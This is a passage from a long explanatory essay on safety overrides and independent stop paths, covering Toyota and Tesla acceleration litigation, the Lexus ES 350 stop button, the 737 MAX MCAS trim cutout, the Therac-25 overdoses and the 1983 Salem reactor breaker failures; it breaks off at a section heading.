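A federal case over another 2005 Camry raised the question of whether a plaintiff has to identify the bug. In April 2009, Ida St. John, then 83, had stopped at a stop sign in front of a school in Columbus, Georgia. She testified that the car shot forward when she lifted her foot from the brake and that braking did nothing. The car crossed the schoolyard and hit a brick column at the gymnasium entrance. She died in 2012, and her grandson continued the lawsuit.

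Judge James Selna had to rule on sixteen motions to exclude expert testimony, most of them from Toyota, and on Toyota's request to end the case without a trial. In *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, Selna (2013) acknowledged that no single expert had offered a self-sufficient opinion that an identified defect caused the collision. But he held that the law did not require the plaintiff to name a specific defect, and that several experts could each supply part of the argument.

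Each expert opinion still had to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and help the jury with a question in the case. Selna excluded two opinions of Allan Kam, a former NHTSA lawyer: that the agency was biased towards finding mechanical faults and driver error, and that it lacked expertise in automotive electronics. Kam had no training in automotive electronics, had not explained how his experience supported his conclusions, and did not address this car or collision.

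Selna was more receptive to a physician's opinion that the crash injuries had contributed to St. John's death. Toyota objected that the physician had ignored a later fall in which she broke her hip. Selna answered that this objection affected the weight of the testimony, and that Toyota could raise it in cross-examination. He added that experts may build on each other's work, but that courts examine an opinion more closely when the analysis behind it was prepared for a lawsuit. This matters in software cases, where an expert on architecture may have to rely on colleagues who have read a confidential program.

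The judge dismissed the claims of negligence and of a manufacturing defect, a fault in the making of one particular car. He left a jury to decide whether the Camry's design was defective and whether Toyota had failed to warn about known dangers. He wrote that a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff, according to Claims Journal's *Toyota Must Face Trial in Federal Sudden-Acceleration Case* (2013). This low bar required only enough evidence to justify a trial, and the ruling did not decide whether the software had caused the crash.

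### Cummings's objection: where was the driver's foot?

The most detailed technical criticism of the Bookout verdict came from David Cummings, a software engineer who studied Barr's testimony and slides. *Why every embedded software developer should care about the Toyota verdict* (Cummings, 2017) summarizes a peer-reviewed article he had published with the engineers' association IEEE and concludes that the jury got it wrong.

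His argument turns on the position of Bookout's foot when Task X supposedly died. The monitor chip's brake echo check closes the throttle about 200 milliseconds after the driver presses or fully releases the brake. It stalls the engine about three seconds later. If the check works, a dead task becomes dangerous only in particular circumstances:

| Driver's foot when Task X dies | Throttle position left behind | What happens when the driver brakes | What a runaway would also require |
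|---|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator | Open | The check closes the throttle | Failure of the check |
| On the brake | Idle | The car slows normally | A second corruption that opens the throttle |
| On neither pedal | Idle, except for a few milliseconds after the driver releases the accelerator | The check closes the throttle if it is open | Failure of the check, plus either death in that brief interval or a second corruption |

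The throttle is at idle in the second case because Task X runs every 8 milliseconds. A driver takes far longer to move a foot from the accelerator to the brake, so Task X has time to detect the released accelerator and command idle before the driver presses the brake.

One version of Barr's theory required a corruption that killed Task X, an open throttle at that moment, and a brake echo check that failed to act. Cummings found no support in the trial evidence for the last two. Barr had agreed in cross-examination that Bookout slowed the car and took the exit, and that the trouble began on the roughly 1,000-foot ramp. Bookout had said in her deposition that she braked to leave the highway, so the throttle was probably at idle.

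Barr testified that the check was not fully reliable, but when asked why, he said he would have to consult his report. The check had worked in every test he discussed where the driver moved from the accelerator to the brake. Barr answered that such tests cover a tiny part of the possible states of the car and its software. That is true, but it gives no reason to think the check failed in this crash.

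The other version does not require the check to fail. Bookout has her foot on the brake, Task X dies, and a corrupted throttle command opens the throttle. The check stays inactive until she takes her foot fully off the brake. Barr's evidence that many people pump the brakes without fully releasing them fits this sequence and would explain reports that a car sped up as the driver pumped. The test at 45 mph confirmed that the check stays inactive in this situation, but it does not show how an ordinary driver's throttle would open with a foot already on the brake.

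Barr relied on a second corruption to explain that. He compared memory corruptions to ricocheting bullets, which can hit several places. Cummings considered two possibilities. If the two corruptions were independent, each was improbable and the combination far more so. If one event caused both, the probabilities should not be multiplied, but Barr had identified no bug that would do this and had not shown that the two locations were close together in memory. Koopman's point that an overflowing stack would run into the operating system's data helps explain how a task could die, but not how the same overflow would reach the throttle command and leave a large number there.

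Cummings argued that an expert needs more than a possibility to call the sequence the likely cause "to a reasonable degree of engineering certainty", though he did not claim it was impossible. This is a strong objection to the proposed mechanism, because the version of the theory that best fits the braking evidence requires an event that nobody had observed in a car. If he is right, the stopping distance would still need an explanation.

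He disclosed that he had not seen Toyota's source code and had relied on what the experts said about it in court. He also disclosed that, after he reviewed the trial materials, several carmakers hired his company on terms he could not reveal.

Cummings also attacked the evidence about the quality of the code. Koopman had told the jury that about a million lines of code contained some 10,000 global variables, which any part of a program can change. He called this a sign of poor quality and said the academic ideal was zero. Cummings downloaded the code of Ballista, a research project that Koopman had led, and counted at least 68 global variables in 8,552 lines. That is almost 8,000 per million lines, not far below the density Koopman had criticized, although a research tool can tolerate habits that an engine controller can't. Cummings also disputes Koopman's estimate of a dangerous fault every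 week or two. None of this affects the vehicle tests, which showed gaps in the safeguards.

### The regulator's answer to Barr

NHTSA gave its own assessment when it rejected petition DP14-003 in May 2015. Robert Ruginis, an electronics engineer, had asked for an investigation after his wife's 2010 Corolla hit a parked car, and he cited Barr's slides. The agency first noted that the Corolla's engine computer came from another supplier, Delphi, and ran different software, but it still evaluated Barr's theory.

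Some of NHTSA's objections match Cummings's. The agency pointed out that Barr had named no specific defect and had not reproduced a runaway under real driving conditions. It called the theory untestable because supporters explained why no one had reproduced a runaway by saying that the number of possible tests was effectively infinite. In the agency's own investigations of faulty embedded controllers, someone had always found the conditions that produced the fault and repeated it in a vehicle. It added that if a task died while the driver was braking, the throttle would freeze at idle, so the danger would be low. That holds unless a second corruption opens the throttle, which the agency said no test had demonstrated.

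NHTSA also tested a prediction of Barr's theory. If Task X stopped running in customers' cars, some drivers should report an accelerator that had stopped responding, or a car that lost power when they touched the brake. Mechanics should find the fault code that the brake echo check sets. NHTSA said its analyses of complaints and warranty data showed no sign of this pattern in any Toyota with an electronic throttle. This is good evidence that Task X did not stop often. A very rare fault could still go unnoticed, especially since most of the other fault codes depended on Task X.

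Barr responded in The Safety Record's *NHTSA Denies Toyota Unintended Acceleration Defect Petition*, which is sharply critical of the agency. He said he had tried to contact NHTSA's defects office when the petition became public, but no one replied. As far as he knew, nobody at NHTSA or NASA had read his full report. He also said that his team had seen more code than NASA and covered more models, and that its tests on two production cars confirmed that software malfunctions could explain at least some of the reported incidents. This last claim is narrower than the conclusion he gave the Oklahoma jury, and the tests support it better.

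### When the log is too coarse

The Corolla had a crash recorder, but its record did not settle the argument. The recorder sampled the car's data once a second and saved about five seconds when it detected an impact. At the moment of impact, the readings showed the brake on, the accelerator released and the engine speed doubled. Ruginis took this as proof that the car had accelerated even though the brake was on.

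However, the readings were not simultaneous, because the recorder received changes in the brake switch at once, while its values for the accelerator and engine speed could be half a second old. NHTSA concluded that the driver had briefly pressed the accelerator between two samples and that the brake switch had come on only around the time of impact. Its tests confirmed that a short, quick press could go unrecorded and produce the final readings. They also showed that the Corolla's brakes could hold the car against full throttle with less than 20 pounds of force on the pedal.

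Chris Caruso, a recorder specialist who had worked for plaintiffs suing Toyota, objected that someone could use the same gaps to claim the driver was pumping the brakes throughout. He also noted in The Safety Record that the engine had stayed at idle speed in the earlier samples while the car sped up. If she had pressed the accelerator, he said, the engine could not have dropped back to idle in time for the next sample. The two readings differ over events that lasted less than a second, so data recorded once a second can't show which is right.

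A second log resolved a similar conflict in a later petition, about a 2010 Lexus hybrid that hit a building. The car's crash recorder showed both the accelerator fully pressed and the brake on. The hybrid control unit received both signals directly from the pedals and logged any time the driver pressed them together, but it logged none during that drive. According to the Federal Register's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2016), NHTSA concluded that the driver had pressed the accelerator first and reached the brake in the last half second.

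The petitioner, James Stobie, pointed out that the crash recorder got its accelerator reading from the engine computer, the component he suspected, so a software fault could corrupt both the throttle and the evidence. NHTSA answered that it had always known where the reading came from and that nobody had found a reproducible way to create such false data. Its argument was stronger for the hybrid unit, whose readings did not pass through the engine computer.

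### Benavides v. Tesla

Recovered data played a much larger part in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S ran off the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. The car struck a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Tesla said it could not find the car's detailed crash data, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's computer.

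With those data, the lawyers did not have to infer whether Autopilot was on or which pedal the driver was pressing. His foot was on the accelerator, and Tesla said he was responsible because pressing it overrode the system's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

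### Design, possible cause and actual cause

The Toyota evidence is strongest on the design of the safeguards. Experts for both sides had stopped tasks in real cars and watched safeguards fail to react, and neither Cummings nor NHTSA disputes that the brake echo check needs the driver to act. The same tests establish a possible cause, since the throttle can stay open when Task X stops running. The Bookout jury accepted that the software had caused the crash, but it had only an inference by exclusion to support that conclusion. This is the weakest part of the case because of Cummings's objection.

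Selna's ruling in *St. John* establishes that a federal jury may consider a design-defect claim even when no expert can identify the bug, but the court did not decide the actual cause. In *Benavides*, the recovered data showed much of what the car and driver had done, and the jury could concentrate on how much of the blame belonged to Tesla's design.

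## Two overrides the operators could not use: the Lexus stop button and the 737 MAX trim cutout

On 28 August 2009, Mark Saylor, a California Highway Patrol officer, was driving three members of his family along a freeway near San Diego when the accelerator of their Lexus ES 350 stuck. His brother-in-law phoned for help and said that they were doing 120 miles an hour, that there were no brakes, and that the freeway ended in half a mile. The dispatcher asked whether they could turn the car off, but he did not answer. At the end of the freeway the Lexus hit another vehicle, left the road and caught fire, killing all four people in the car.

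In a report that Sergeant Hill sent to NHTSA, the county sheriff's investigators blamed a floor mat (Hill, 2009). The Lexus, a dealer's loan car, had a rubber mat on the driver's side that was made for a larger Lexus SUV. The mat's retaining clips were unattached, and the fire had fused the accelerator pedal to the mat. When Hill put the same type of mat into a new ES 350 and pressed the pedal by hand, the mat trapped the pedal every time.

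The investigators could not rule out an electronic fault, because the car was too badly damaged and Toyota's technicians could not read its crash recorder. NHTSA had injected electrical signals into a 2007 ES 350 and reported no weakness. But Ditlow (2010) told the Senate in *Statement of Clarence M. Ditlow* that when his advocacy group, the Center for Auto Safety, asked for the test data, the agency had none to show.

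The best evidence that the mat trapped the pedal comes from a customer who had borrowed the same car earlier that week. He accelerated hard to pass a truck and lifted his foot, but the car kept speeding up, to about 80 or 85 mph. He braked steadily, pushed the ignition button several times without effect, and slowed to 25 or 30 mph on the shoulder, where he managed to shift into neutral and stop. He found the pedal stuck under the mat and told the dealer's receptionist, but the mat was still there when Saylor collected the car.

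### Three ways to stop the Lexus

The ES 350 had a button instead of an ignition key. A tap turned the engine off when the car was parked, but the driver had to hold the button for three seconds when it was moving. A key in an older car physically disconnects the ignition, but this button only sent a request to software, like a stop message typed to an AI agent.

The delay had a sensible purpose, to keep a driver or passenger from shutting off a moving car by accident, but it also made the emergency procedure different from the everyday one. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011) quotes NASA's engineers as finding that people in an emergency fall back on the brief push that has always worked, which here fails however often they repeat it. The driver of a runaway Camry had done this in July 2007, before a crash that killed a man in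 another car.

Nobody knows whether Saylor tried the button. His own car, a different Lexus, also had one, and its manual explained the three-second hold, but the sheriff's investigators thought he probably didn't know about it. At 120 mph, a car covers 528 feet in those three seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota’s runaway-car worries may not stop at floor mats*.

Neutral was a better option because it disconnects the engine from the wheels at any throttle position. However, the shift lever moved through a gate with several turns, and many owners told NHTSA they could not easily find neutral. On the printed diagram, the "N" was closest to the slot for the manual "sport" mode. After the crash, the lever was in a position that matched "drive", but investigators could not establish which gear the car had been in before impact.

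That left the brakes. As in the Camry, they weaken when the throttle is stuck open, because each pump of the pedal drains vacuum from the brake booster and the engine hardly replaces it. The tests attached to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2007) measured the effect in an ES 350:

| | Normal driving | Throttle stuck open |
|---|---|---|
| Pedal force needed to stop | 30 pounds | More than 150 pounds |
| Stopping distance | Less than 200 feet | More than 1,000 feet |

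Long braking against a running engine also overheats the brakes. Saylor's brake pads had melted and bubbled. Witnesses saw a white car moving slowly along the shoulder with its hazard lights on, at about 25 mph by one account, and within about a minute it passed them at high speed. This suggests the brakes held the car for a time and then faded, though the earlier customer's long stop may already have worn them.

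In the same tests, when a driver swerved hard enough to trigger the electronic stability control, the computer closed the throttle even though the pedal was still down. Vacuum returned to the brake booster, which restored power assist to the brakes. Once the swerve ended, the throttle opened again. The computer could therefore already override the accelerator pedal, but Toyota had not programmed it to do so when the driver braked.

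NHTSA knew about all three problems two years before Saylor's crash. Its investigators recorded in 2007 that drivers did not know about the three-second hold. Of the 600 ES 350 owners who answered a survey, 59 reported unintended acceleration, although owners who had had trouble were probably more likely to answer. Toyota recalled 55,000 mats that year and wrote to about 750,000 owners. These steps addressed one cause of a stuck pedal, but drivers still had the same button, lever and brakes if another mat slipped.

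### The remedies and where they stand

A *brake-throttle override* closes the throttle when the driver presses the brake while the accelerator is also down. If the accelerator pedal is trapped, the override immediately cuts engine power and restores vacuum to the brake booster, and the driver needs no special knowledge. Toyota began adding it to existing cars as a software upgrade, but some models could not receive it. The subcommittee chairman, Bart Stupak, complained about this at the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Response by Toyota and NHTSA to Incidents of Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2010).

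NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2012) proposed to require the override in cars and light trucks with electronic throttles. Some drivers objected that it would interfere with deliberate use of both pedals, for example when changing gear in a sports car. Others pointed out that it might not help if the electronics had failed. This second objection applies to the Camry, where the override ran inside the same task that Barr feared would stop running.

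NHTSA withdrew the proposal seven years later, explaining in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2019) that every light vehicle on sale in the US for model year 2018 already had the override and that it did not expect any manufacturer to remove it. A critic in the Los Angeles Times' *Auto safety regulator scraps its proposal to prevent unintended acceleration* (2019) objected that this left no performance standard and nothing to prevent carmakers from selling the override as a luxury. No US rule therefore sets how quickly the override must act or how short the stop must be.

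There has been less progress on the stop button. NHTSA's 2011 proposal would have required a half-second hold, whether the car was moving or parked, and a shutdown within one second of the first push. A car going 120 mph would travel at most 176 feet in that time. Very quick taps would still fail, but they would also fail in a parked car, so owners would learn how to press the button through daily use. An engineering society's voluntary guideline allowed holds of up to two seconds in a moving car.

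NHTSA had still not finished the rule in December 2024. In its *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024), the agency promised a revised proposal for summer 2025. Its research focused on a different danger of keyless cars, carbon monoxide from engines left running in garages. Senator Markey's office (2025) released a letter complaining that the proposal had not appeared.

### How one sensor could push a 737 MAX into a dive

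The trim cutout on Boeing's 737 MAX worked as designed, and on one flight the crew used it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 aboard.

In both accidents, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. The MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which makes the nose too easy to raise when it is already pointing steeply up. Boeing added MCAS to counter this by tilting the *stabilizer*, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots raise and lower the nose with the control column, which moves hinged panels on the stabilizer's rear edge. They *trim* the aircraft by tilting the whole stabilizer, so that they don't have to keep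 pulling or pushing the column. The stabilizer is much larger than the panels, so if it tilts far enough, a pilot cannot hold the nose up even by pulling the column all the way back.

MCAS was meant to act only when the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air, was too steep. A 737 has two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight, so a single faulty sensor could activate it wrongly. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found in its final report on Lion Air flight 610 that a repair shop had miscalibrated the aircraft's sensor so that it read about 21 degrees too high.

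With the flaps up and the autopilot off, the false reading set off this cycle:

1. MCAS tilted the stabilizer nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds.
2. The pilot pressed the electric trim switches on the control column, which interrupted MCAS and tilted the stabilizer back.
3. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS checked the same sensor, found the same false angle and started again, with another 2.5 degrees available.

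A pilot who undid only part of each movement therefore ended up with more nose-down trim every time. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back also stopped automatic nose-down trim. Boeing bypassed this natural override for MCAS, which had to work while a pilot was pulling back.

The pilots of flight 610 did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. The captain trimmed against it more than twenty times and kept the aircraft flying. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed in shorter bursts, and the aircraft dived.

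Two *cutout switches* on the center console could have ended the cycle by disconnecting the electric trim motor. Another crew had used them the night before, on the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor, and had flown on to Jakarta while trimming by hand. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them. That crew did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next pilots did not know what had worked.

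### What the cutout took away

After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to tell pilots about the cutout. Its directive noted that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column *before* they flipped the switches. The order of these steps turned out to be critical. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (2019) reconstructed flight 302 from its recorders in a preliminary report. A higher number for the stabilizer means more nose-up trim:

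| Time after MCAS first acted | What happened | Stabilizer position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 seconds | MCAS trimmed nose-down | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| From 12 seconds | Pilots trimmed nose-up briefly | 2.1 to 2.4 |
| From 20 seconds | MCAS acted again | 2.4 to 0.4 |
| From 28 seconds | Pilots trimmed nose-up for longer | 0.4 to 2.3 |
| 35 to 41 seconds | Pilots used the cutout, and the next MCAS command had no effect | 2.3 |
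| About 3 minutes 11 seconds | Electric trim was on again, and pilots trimmed up briefly | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| About 3 minutes 20 seconds | MCAS acted for the last time | 2.3 to 1.0 |

The cutout stopped MCAS, but the stabilizer remained more than two degrees from where it had started. The cutout had also turned off the electric motor that could have moved it back. The pilots still had a hand-cranked wheel connected to the stabilizer by cables. The first officer tried it and reported that it was not working.

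The wheel was hard to turn because air was pressing on the tail. That load grows roughly with the square of speed, so it is about twice as great at 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum operating speed, as at 240. Flight 302 exceeded 340 knots with its engines near takeoff power. Pulling the column back to hold the nose up added to the load on the mechanism. After about two and a half minutes, with both pilots pulling, the crew evidently switched the electric trim back on. This restored the motor but also reconnected MCAS, and the aircraft dived half a minute before the recording ended.

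On the previous generation of 737s, one cutout switch disconnected the automatic trim but left the pilots' own trim switches working. On the MAX, either cutout switch disconnected both. The older arrangement might have let the crew of flight 302 stop MCAS and then undo its trim changes, although pilots following the standard checklist would have flipped both cutout switches.

Investigators disagree about how much the crew could have done with the controls they had. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accepted that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but argued in its 2022 comments on Ethiopia's final report that pilots who followed the existing procedures could have recovered. Reducing engine power would have kept the manual trim wheel easier to turn. But the pilots would have had to complete the procedures while alarms were sounding and the aircraft was close to the ground, so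 recovery depended on how fast they could react.

### The four-second pilot

Boeing rated a false MCAS activation as less than catastrophic partly because it expected pilots to correct it quickly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, reported that federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The crew of flight 302 first trimmed against MCAS after about 12 seconds and used the cutout after at least 35. Boeing's assumption covered the first correction, so the fairer comparison is 12 seconds, which is three times the assumed figure.

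The NTSB reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019) that Boeing had tested this assumption by simulating the stabilizer's movement without the faulty sensor that would cause it. In the real flights, that sensor also activated the captain's stall warning, which shakes the control column, and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had to find one fault among several apparent ones.

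The FAA let the MAX fly again in the US in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once for each high-angle event, and it can't move the stabilizer farther than a pilot can counter by pulling the column.

### What an override has to provide

The two cases suggest five requirements for an override. The operator has to know how it behaves in an emergency, be able to reach it, and get a result in time. The override also has to be strong enough to overcome the fault and leave the operator able to repair the damage.

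The Lexus driver and the Lion Air crew lacked knowledge that an earlier driver and crew had gained by surviving the same fault in the same machine. Neither the dealer nor the airline had passed it on. Training alone is also a weak substitute for good design. Saylor was trained in high-speed driving and the Ethiopian crew chose the right switches, yet both crashed.

An override's strength can depend on how quickly the operator uses it, because both of these overrides weakened while the fault continued. The Lexus's brakes overheated and lost their vacuum, and the 737's trim wheel stiffened as the aircraft accelerated. Testing an override only at the start of a fault will make it look stronger than it is. Engineers should also test it after the fault has run for as long as a confused operator might let it.

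The need for repair is easiest to overlook when a fault's effects persist after the fault is stopped. Shifting a car into neutral stops the engine from adding speed, and the driver can then brake, but stopping MCAS left the stabilizer where MCAS had put it. When a fault has lasting effects like this, the override should disconnect the faulty automation while keeping the operator's own controls powered, or return the machine to a recoverable state before cutting the power.

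## Two machines with and without a second stop path: Therac-25 and the Salem reactor

The Therac-25 and the older Therac-20, two radiotherapy machines in use in the 1980s, shared a programming fault, but only the Therac-25 is known to have injured patients. It relied largely on software to keep its beam safe, and it gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. On the Therac-20, which had an independent stop path, the fault blew fuses. Comparing the two machines comes close to a natural experiment on the value of such a path.

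### From hardware interlocks to software checks

Both machines accelerate electrons into a narrow beam that can destroy tumors. The electrons treat shallow tissue. For deeper tissue, the machine fires them at a target to produce X-rays. On the Therac-25, a rotating turntable puts the right equipment in the beam's path:

- In the electron position, magnets spread the beam over the treatment area.
- In the X-ray position, the beam hits the target, and a cone-shaped flattener evens out the X-rays. The flattener absorbs so much radiation that the electron current has to be about 100 times greater.
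- In the field-light position, a mirror and a lamp show the operator where the beam will land. The beam itself should be off.

The main danger is a beam of X-ray strength when the turntable is in one of the other positions.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French partner built the Therac-20 by adding a computer to a machine that could already run without one, and they kept its hardware interlocks. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the company decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection. The same program positioned the turntable and checked its position, so both jobs lay in what Koopman would call one fault containment region. A single programmer had written the program in assembly language over several years, starting from code for an earlier model.

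AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justification.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose, in rads | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Unknown |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Unknown |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No figure | Unknown |
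| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Fast editing |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 25,000 when AECL recreated the fault | Fast editing |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | One-byte counter |

A typical single treatment is about 200 rads.

### The eight-second edit

On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected it quickly, and the following happened:

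1. When she first reached the bottom of the screen, a data-entry routine looked up the X-ray settings and began setting the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. Within those eight seconds she moved the cursor up, changed the mode to electron and returned to the bottom of the screen.
3. The routine should have detected the edit and started again. However, it looked for edits only while a certain flag was set, and the program cleared the flag after the first magnet instead of the last.
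4. A separate task read the new mode and moved the turntable to the electron position. No part of the program compared the turntable's position with the other settings.
5. The console displayed "beam ready", and she turned the beam on.

The patient felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back. The machine shut off its own beam, but only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. The beam had also saturated the chambers that measure the dose, so the console showed 6 units delivered out of 202. The console also showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a "treatment pause", which the operator could clear with one key. She pressed the key as the patient was getting up to find help, and the beam came on again. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

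AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction and suggested an electrical problem. An independent firm found none, and the clinic resumed treatments on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. Both men died from their overdoses.

Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. After many attempts they produced Malfunction 54 and realized that it depended on how fast the operator edited the entries. Hager had to practice before he could type fast enough to cause it at will. His first measurement was 804 rads, but his instrument had saturated, and after adjusting it he measured more than 4,000. An AECL engineer called the next day to say he could not reproduce the fault, and Hager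 told him to type faster.

NHTSA found this kind of demonstration missing from Barr's theory about Toyota. Hager had no log, but the operator could repeat her actions for him on the machine that had failed.

### The counter that returned to zero

The second documented fault caused the overdose of 17 January 1987 in Yakima. The operator had put the turntable in the field-light position to align the patient and then gave the "set" command, which should have moved it back for treatment.

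During setup, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times, adding 1 to a variable called Class3 on each pass. Another task checked the turntable's position only if Class3 was not zero. But Class3 was a single byte, with a maximum value of 255, so every 256th pass returned it to zero and the other task skipped the check. The operator gave the command when Class3 was zero, and the full beam came on with only the mirror in its path.

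The prescription was 86 rads. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April from complications related to the overdose. AECL's repair set Class3 to a fixed value on each pass instead of adding 1 to it.

### What the Therac-20 did with the same fault

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a University of Chicago radiation therapy center, looked for the Therac-25's editing fault on a Therac-20 but at first could not find it. Fuses and circuit breakers on the machine had always tripped when a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week, and then not again for months. Borger found that new students edited the settings in unusual ways, and that certain editing sequences triggered the Therac-25 software error and blew the fuses. When the error occurred, separate circuits that monitored how the beam was being spread kept it from turning on.

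The comparison covers only the editing fault, because Leveson and Turner do not report whether the Therac-20 also had the faulty counter. The two machines also differed in other ways. The comparison is still strong evidence, because Borger could trigger the fault and see which part of the machine stopped it.

The interlocks also hid the fault. Nobody had treated the blown fuses as a sign of dangerous software, and AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the two models shared routines. The older machine's years of use without an injury were therefore poor evidence that its code was safe to reuse without the hardware interlocks.

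### How Leveson and Turner reconstructed the causes

Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents. She and Turner worked from lawsuits, letters and the files of US and Canadian regulators, and looked for more than one source for the important facts. They could not get details of how AECL developed the software or learn anything about the programmer's background. Their account of the editing fault follows AECL's description to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which they say leaves some questions unanswered. They could not link the first three accidents to a particular software error.

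After the Hamilton overdose, AECL blamed a small switch that sensed the turntable's position, although it could not make the switch fail. It then told hospitals that its repair had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". Staff in Yakima cited this claim to explain why they had not suspected an overdose in December 1985. Meanwhile, a consultant and the Canadian regulator had asked for a position sensor independent of the computer, but AECL did not agree to add one until after the sixth accident.

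The final repairs in 1987 included that sensor and a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single high pulse. After a dose fault, the operator now had to enter the whole prescription again. Ed Miller, an FDA official, wrote that the agency could not be certain that all the software problems had been found, but was confident that the new hardware and software protections would prevent catastrophic results. Unlike fixing individual bugs, a second stop path can protect against a fault that nobody has discovered.

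### Salem's two breakers

The Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had duplicate stopping hardware, and both copies failed together in February 1983. In a fast shutdown of this type of reactor, called a *trip* or *scram*, the protection system cuts the power holding up the control rods, and they fall into the core. At Salem, this power passed through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would drop the rods.

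Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The *undervoltage attachment* released a latch when the protection system removed its voltage, and the *shunt trip* opened the breaker by a separate mechanism. Automatic signals went only to the undervoltage attachment, while the manual switch in the control room operated both devices.

On 25 February, during the startup of Unit 1, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. The operators shut the reactor down by hand 25 seconds later, according to *Licensee Event Report* (Frahm, 1983), the plant's notice to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, a later technical report, gives the delay as about 30 seconds and confirms that the manual trip worked through the shunt devices. The reactor was at low power, and nothing was damaged.

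The same failure had occurred three days earlier without anyone noticing. On 22 February, the operators saw the water level falling and tripped the reactor themselves, by chance about three seconds after the automatic signal had failed to do so. The plant's computer recorded the sequence, but the staff did not examine the printout closely until 26 February, after NRC inspectors asked questions. By then they had restarted the reactor with the same breakers.

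### Why two breakers were not independent

Both breakers were the same model, depended on the same kind of attachment for automatic trips, and got the same maintenance. The NRC's review, *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983), concluded that they failed mainly because of excessive wear, which poor lubrication and improper maintenance had accelerated. Dust and frequent operation may have contributed. Nobody had done preventive maintenance on the breakers since they were installed, and the plant had no written procedure for it.

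There had been warnings on Salem's Unit 2, where one breaker failed a test in August 1982 and one failed during a real trip on 6 January 1983. In January the redundant breaker opened and the reactor shut down, but the failure should still have raised the question of whether the remaining breakers had the same problem.

The plant responded by having all the undervoltage attachments on Unit 1 cleaned, lubricated and adjusted that month, with a representative of the manufacturer, Westinghouse, supervising. But the work did not follow Westinghouse's latest recommendations. It also received no quality review, because the work orders classed it as unrelated to safety. Staff had made that decision using an equipment list that did not include the breakers. Both breakers opened correctly on 20 February and failed two days later.

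The exact mechanism of the failure remains uncertain because someone lubricated the attachments and worked them by hand afterward. They never stuck again, and Westinghouse said this handling would have hidden any evidence of excess friction. Westinghouse still classified the possible causes as maintenance problems.

The β term in the common-cause formula represents this kind of shared weakness, and adding a second identical breaker does not reduce it. The shunt trip helped because it was a different device, but it was only partly independent because it had to open the same two breakers. Neither attachment could have opened a breaker with welded contacts.

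The manual trip also depended on people. On 25 February, the operators spent 20 to 30 seconds assessing the plant before they acted, and took about half an hour to realize that the automatic system had failed. On 22 February, an operator had pulled the handle off the manual trip switch and had to refit it before using the switch. Dircks cites an analysis of the worst case, in which the reactor loses feedwater, the water that carries its heat away. Even if the reactor did not trip, the pressure would stay within design limits if the operators stopped the turbine within about a minute and a half, so they had time to respond manually but not to make a long diagnosis first.

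### The rule that followed

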